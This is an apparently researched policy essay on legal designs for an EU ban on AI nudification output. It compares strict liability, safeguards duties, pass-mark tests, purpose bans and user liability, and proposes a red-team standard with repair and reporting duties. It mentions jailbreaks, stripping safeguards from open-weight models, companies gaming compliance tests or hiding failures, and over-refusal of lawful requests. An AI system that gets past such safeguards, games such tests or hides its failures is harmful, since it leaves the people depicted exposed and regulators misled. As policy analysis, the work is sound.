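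By 17 April, Parliament and Council negotiators had agreed to frame the ban narrowly so that it would not cover harmless systems, according to the Council of the European Union's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). A draft recital from 30 April, in the Council's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2026), describes the provider's duty as "an obligation of means rather than ends". Under such an obligation, a provider must take care to prevent the banned output but does not have to guarantee that none is produced.

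Some politicians made the ban sound stronger than that. TechCentral.ie's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* quotes Michael McNamara, who co-led the Parliament's work on the law, as saying, "Now we are stopping it at source." Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen was closer to the text. According to *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*, she threatened to hold providers to account if they don't make enough effort.

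A legislator could word the ban in at least five ways: make providers liable for every forbidden output, require safeguards, set a numerical pass mark, ban systems built to produce the forbidden output, or make only the user liable.

### Paying for every forbidden image

Suppose the company had to pay €2,000 to the person shown in each of its 3,650 forbidden images a year, however careful it had been. It would owe €7.3 million annually. A better classifier that cost €3 million a year and halved the failures would save €3.65 million, so the company would buy it. A second improvement at the same price would halve the failures again but save only about €1.8 million, so the company would not buy it and would keep paying for the remaining 1,825 images.

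In general, if a company spends $x$ on safeguards, lets through $N(x)$ forbidden images and pays $h$ for each, it will choose the $x$ that minimises

$$x + h\,N(x)$$

This calculation does not require $N(x)$ to reach zero. The rule moves the cost of the remaining failures from the people in the pictures to the company, which knows its filters best and can spread the cost across its customers. Courts also don't have to decide which classifier was good enough. Under a safeguards duty, if none of the company's competitors used the better classifier, the company might lawfully save the €3 million by not using it either, and the people in the pictures would receive no compensation.

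### Is it unfair to demand the impossible?

Product law has sometimes imposed liability for breaking a rule that nobody can fully keep, although providers can object that nobody should be liable for this. Under the EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive (85/374/EEC), a producer must compensate people for injuries from a defective product even if the producer took every care. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect.

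The High Court of England and Wales applied this rule in 2001 in *A v National Blood Authority*. The claimants had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions, some of them when no available test could detect the virus in a particular bag of blood. The judge held the authority liable anyway. Doctors knew of the risk, the public was entitled to expect uninfected blood, and it was no defence that nobody could have avoided the harm.

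Jailbreaks are also a known risk, so a court that followed this reasoning would not excuse a provider merely because some cannot be prevented. The comparison is inexact because nobody was trying to infect the blood, whereas a user makes an intimate image on purpose. The claimants also had to show that the blood was defective, so even this rule does not impose liability for every injury. In 2016, another English judge disagreed that avoidability is always irrelevant.

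The remedy matters more than any of these differences. The patients received compensation, whereas a fine or a prison sentence also expresses blame. It is hard to blame a provider for a failure that no amount of care would have prevented, so the fairness objection is weak against compensation but strong against a criminal offence. The UK's House of Lords nonetheless backed Baroness Kidron's proposal to make it an offence to develop or supply chatbots that generate content linked to terrorism, violence or threats to public safety. The House of Commons rejected it on 14 April 2026, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood (2026).

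Large penalties can make up for violations that go undetected. If only one victim in 50 discovers the picture and traces it to the service, a company that owes €2,000 for each proven image will pay an average of €40 for each image it produces. To restore the full €2,000 incentive, a court would have to award 50 times as much, or €100,000, for each proven image. This is a better argument for penalties as high as Minnesota's than the idea that every failure is blameworthy, though a careful provider may still find it unfair to pay for failures that others have hidden.

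### Side effects of strict liability

If a company must pay for every forbidden image but not for refusing lawful requests, it will refuse too many lawful requests. With the classifier from the earlier threshold example, reducing the number of forbidden images missed from 100 to ten a day would mean refusing about 1.3 million more lawful edits a day, or nearly 15,000 for each forbidden image prevented. If each refusal costs the company one cent in lost business, the stricter setting saves it money once liability exceeds about €150 per image. This calculation leaves out the inconvenience to customers.

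EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position paper by nine rights organisations, warns that even under the EU's milder rule, a broad ban could encourage over-filtering and affect consensual adult expression, sex workers, and information about sexual and reproductive health.

A legislator could limit the damage by capping refusals, as China does in its test. With the same classifier, a 5% cap would leave the company paying for nearly 100 forbidden images a day. That is acceptable if the company can treat the payments as an ordinary business expense, but not if each image is a crime.

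Strict liability also makes it expensive to look for failures. If one victim in 50 makes a claim, the company in the first example pays €146,000 a year. A monitoring programme that found the other images could expose it to the full €7.3 million, and its own test records would be the best evidence against it. A safeguards duty encourages testing, at least in principle, because a company that never tests has little evidence that it took adequate care.

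The burden would be heaviest for developers of open-weight models, who cannot count the images other people make or switch off copies of the model. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Addition to the AI Act*, argue that a third party that removes a model's safeguards and builds a new application should be liable. They work for AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation that also signed EDRi's paper. The EU's 2024 product liability directive covers software but exempts free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially.

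This is fair to a developer whose safeguards were hard to remove, but less convincing if anyone can delete the filter in a minute, especially since that person may be anonymous. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the German think tank Agora Digital Transformation, calls for the EU's rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models as well.

### Judging the provider's effort

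Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann make the main case for a duty to implement safeguards. They consider it virtually impossible to guarantee that nobody can circumvent a system's security measures. They would therefore hold companies liable only for failing to implement adequate safeguards, and would not ban systems whose safeguards users can bypass only "with considerable effort". EDRi also opposes liability merely because someone can jailbreak a general-purpose system. However, it objected to adding the ban through a rushed simplification law and urged the Parliament to reject the whole package.

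A duty to have safeguards can also change behaviour without requiring perfect prevention. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), expects the EU ban to "at least force large companies to think more about protective measures".

The drawback for victims is that a provider can comply in full and still produce a banned image of them. If the provider hasn't complied, it holds most of the evidence. Shultz and colleagues describe how existing rules already leave victims to find and report the images themselves. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, linked to deepfake pornography. The headline figure of one in six women members should be read with care, because it includes pages that only carried a request for images or a link to a nudification tool. The researchers found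 live manipulated images of eight members, all women.

Shultz and colleagues propose "failure to prevent" liability, modelled on British law, for app stores, payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars. Under the UK's Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win business, unless the company proves it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery.

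A similar rule for AI providers would answer much of the victims' complaint. The victim would have to show that the system produced the image, and the provider would then have to prove its safeguards were adequate. A careful provider would still escape liability, but it couldn't win just because outsiders lacked access to its test records. Small developers would find this harder because they would have to document their precautions before anything went wrong.

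### Counting failures against a pass mark

With a numerical pass mark, a company knows before launch whether it may sell its product, and every company has the same target. Legislators must also state the failure rate they will tolerate, which is honest but politically difficult, particularly for CSAM.

Companies can tune their systems to pass a test, and a bad system can also pass by luck. In China's refusal test, which allows 15 failures in 300 questions, a model with a true failure rate of 7% has about a 10% chance of passing on a random sample. If a company can take the test three times and submit the best result, the chance rises to about 28%.

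A regulator can reduce both problems by keeping the questions secret, changing them each time and counting every attempt. It can also treat a pass as a minimum, so that a company that passes but ignores a known jailbreak is still liable. Even with these measures, the test would still be weak against attackers who adapt.

### Tools built for abuse, and the people who use tools to abuse

France's wording has a big practical advantage. An inspector can prove a product's purpose from its advertisements without testing it, and the provider of an ordinary image editor can comply without blocking lawful requests. Some of the evidence is blatant. Shultz and colleagues found 22 members of the European Parliament featured on "gateway" sites, where a page with the politician's biography or portrait links to a nudification tool.

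But a pure purpose ban would not have covered Grok if xAI had designed its picture editor for general use. Companies could also rename a nudification tool as a clothing editor. A court can look past the name, and Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann suggest judging a system by its functions, possible applications, objectives and training data. The more a court relies on these factors, though, the closer it gets to asking what the provider should have foreseen, which is the question under a safeguards duty.

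Making only the user liable places the blame on the person who chose to cause the harm and leaves developers of general-purpose tools free to serve their lawful customers. The main objection, made in France's own comments, is that criminal law mostly acts after the harm is done and doesn't keep the tools off the market. Shultz and colleagues add that offenders are often hard to identify.

A hosted service can keep account records and preserve them when someone complains, which makes it easier to identify a user who breaks the ban. Such records may not exist for a model that runs on a home computer. User liability therefore works best alongside duties for providers, and it is weakest for models run on home computers, which are also the hardest to recall.

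Enforcement against companies has a similar gap, because many operators of nudification sites are anonymous or based outside the EU. Shultz and colleagues therefore focus on the businesses these sites depend on. They also want search engines to remove every result for a domain that authorities have seized. In late September 2026, searches for ten members' names still returned results from a site seized in June.

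The designs differ most in the evidence they require and in who bears the harm when a careful provider's system fails:

| Design | What someone must prove | Useful evidence | Who bears the harm if a careful provider's system fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for every output | The system produced this image of this person without consent | The image, a watermark or log that links it to the system, and the victim's statement | The provider |
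| Safeguards duty | The safeguards were inadequate, or adequate if the burden is on the provider | Test records, competitors' practice, repair times and a safety case | The person depicted |
| Pass mark | The failure rate was above or below the limit | A valid random sample, a record of every attempt and the grader's error rates | The person depicted |
| Purpose ban | Someone built or marketed the system for the material | Advertisements, instructions, default settings and training data | The person depicted |
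| User liability | This user deliberately made the image without consent | Account records, the request and the user's device | The user, if the victim can find and sue them |

A legislator can combine these designs. The fairness argument supports fining providers only for inadequate safeguards, while requiring hosted services to compensate identifiable victims even if the services were careful. A purpose ban could cover the tools that have no lawful use.

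### What "reliably prevent" could mean in numbers

Seck and Maier warn that providers may interpret the "effectiveness" of safeguards differently. They want the law to make providers explain in detail how their safeguards work and how well they should perform, so that independent technologists can test those claims. "Reliably prevent" would be much easier to test if the Commission's guidelines, or a later technical standard, specified an attacker, a test, a repair deadline and a duty to report. The figures below are only illustrations.

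The standard could define an attacker as an adult with ordinary accounts who spends up to eight hours and €200 and may use any published method, but doesn't alter the software. It could require that at most 5% of such attackers obtain a forbidden image.

To test this, an independent body could hire 60 people who fit the description and have each attack the service separately. For intimate images, the testers could use photographs of themselves, as the Reuters reporters did with Grok. If none succeeds, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 5% on the success rate among such people. The test would take 480 hours, far fewer than the 1,736 hours that red-teamers spent on one version of Anthropic's classifiers. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 people and 2,400 hours.

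The invented service would fail. If each tester sends one request a minute and each request has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, about 38% of testers will get an image within eight hours. To pass, the company could improve its classifiers or close accounts after a few blocked attempts.

Requiring that none of the 60 testers succeed would be hard on careful companies, because they would need a failure rate of about one in 42,000 requests to have an even chance of passing. With 95 testers, the regulator could allow one to succeed and still support the 5% bound. For CSAM, only authorised testers could run such a test.

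A test result becomes outdated when someone publishes a new jailbreak, so the standard also needs a repair deadline. Shultz and colleagues note that American and British rules now require the removal of AI-generated intimate images within 48 hours, whereas the EU sets no fixed deadline. Those rules concern images that already exist, but a law could also give providers 48 hours to block a reported jailbreak. A jailbreak that yields 1,000 images a day could then produce only about 2,000 more after it was reported. A provider that needed longer to repair the flaw properly would have to switch off the affected function until it had done so. Testers should then check the repair against variations of the attack.

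The reporting duty has to overcome the incentive to stay silent. Suppose reporting a failure costs the company $r$, somebody else will expose an unreported failure with probability $q$, and the penalty for hiding it is $P$. A company that cares only about money will report if

$$r < qP$$

If reporting a failure costs €10,000 and the chance of exposure is one in 50, the penalty for not reporting has to exceed €500,000. A regulator could lower the cost of reporting, $r$, by not fining companies for failures that they report and repair on time. It could raise the chance of exposure, $q$, by protecting outside researchers, or by requiring a channel through which users can report vulnerabilities, as Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann recommend. Providers could publish their test results and the number of failures, but give the methods that got past their safeguards only to the regulator.

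A fixed figure could still be stricter than any provider can meet. The words "as feasible", which the April draft had in square brackets, would avoid that problem, but they would also allow poor results if the whole industry performed poorly. A compromise would be to set a figure that the best current systems can meet and review it every year.

For open-weight models, the standard would also have to specify how much the attacker may alter the software, for example by limiting hours and computing costs. If the limit allowed an evening of retraining on a home computer, few capable image generators would be likely to pass, judging by Creţu and colleagues' experiments with filtered models. If it allowed no changes, a developer could comply with a filter that users can delete in a minute. The EU text leaves this limit to regulators and courts, although the limit could determine whether anyone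 may lawfully release an open-weight model.
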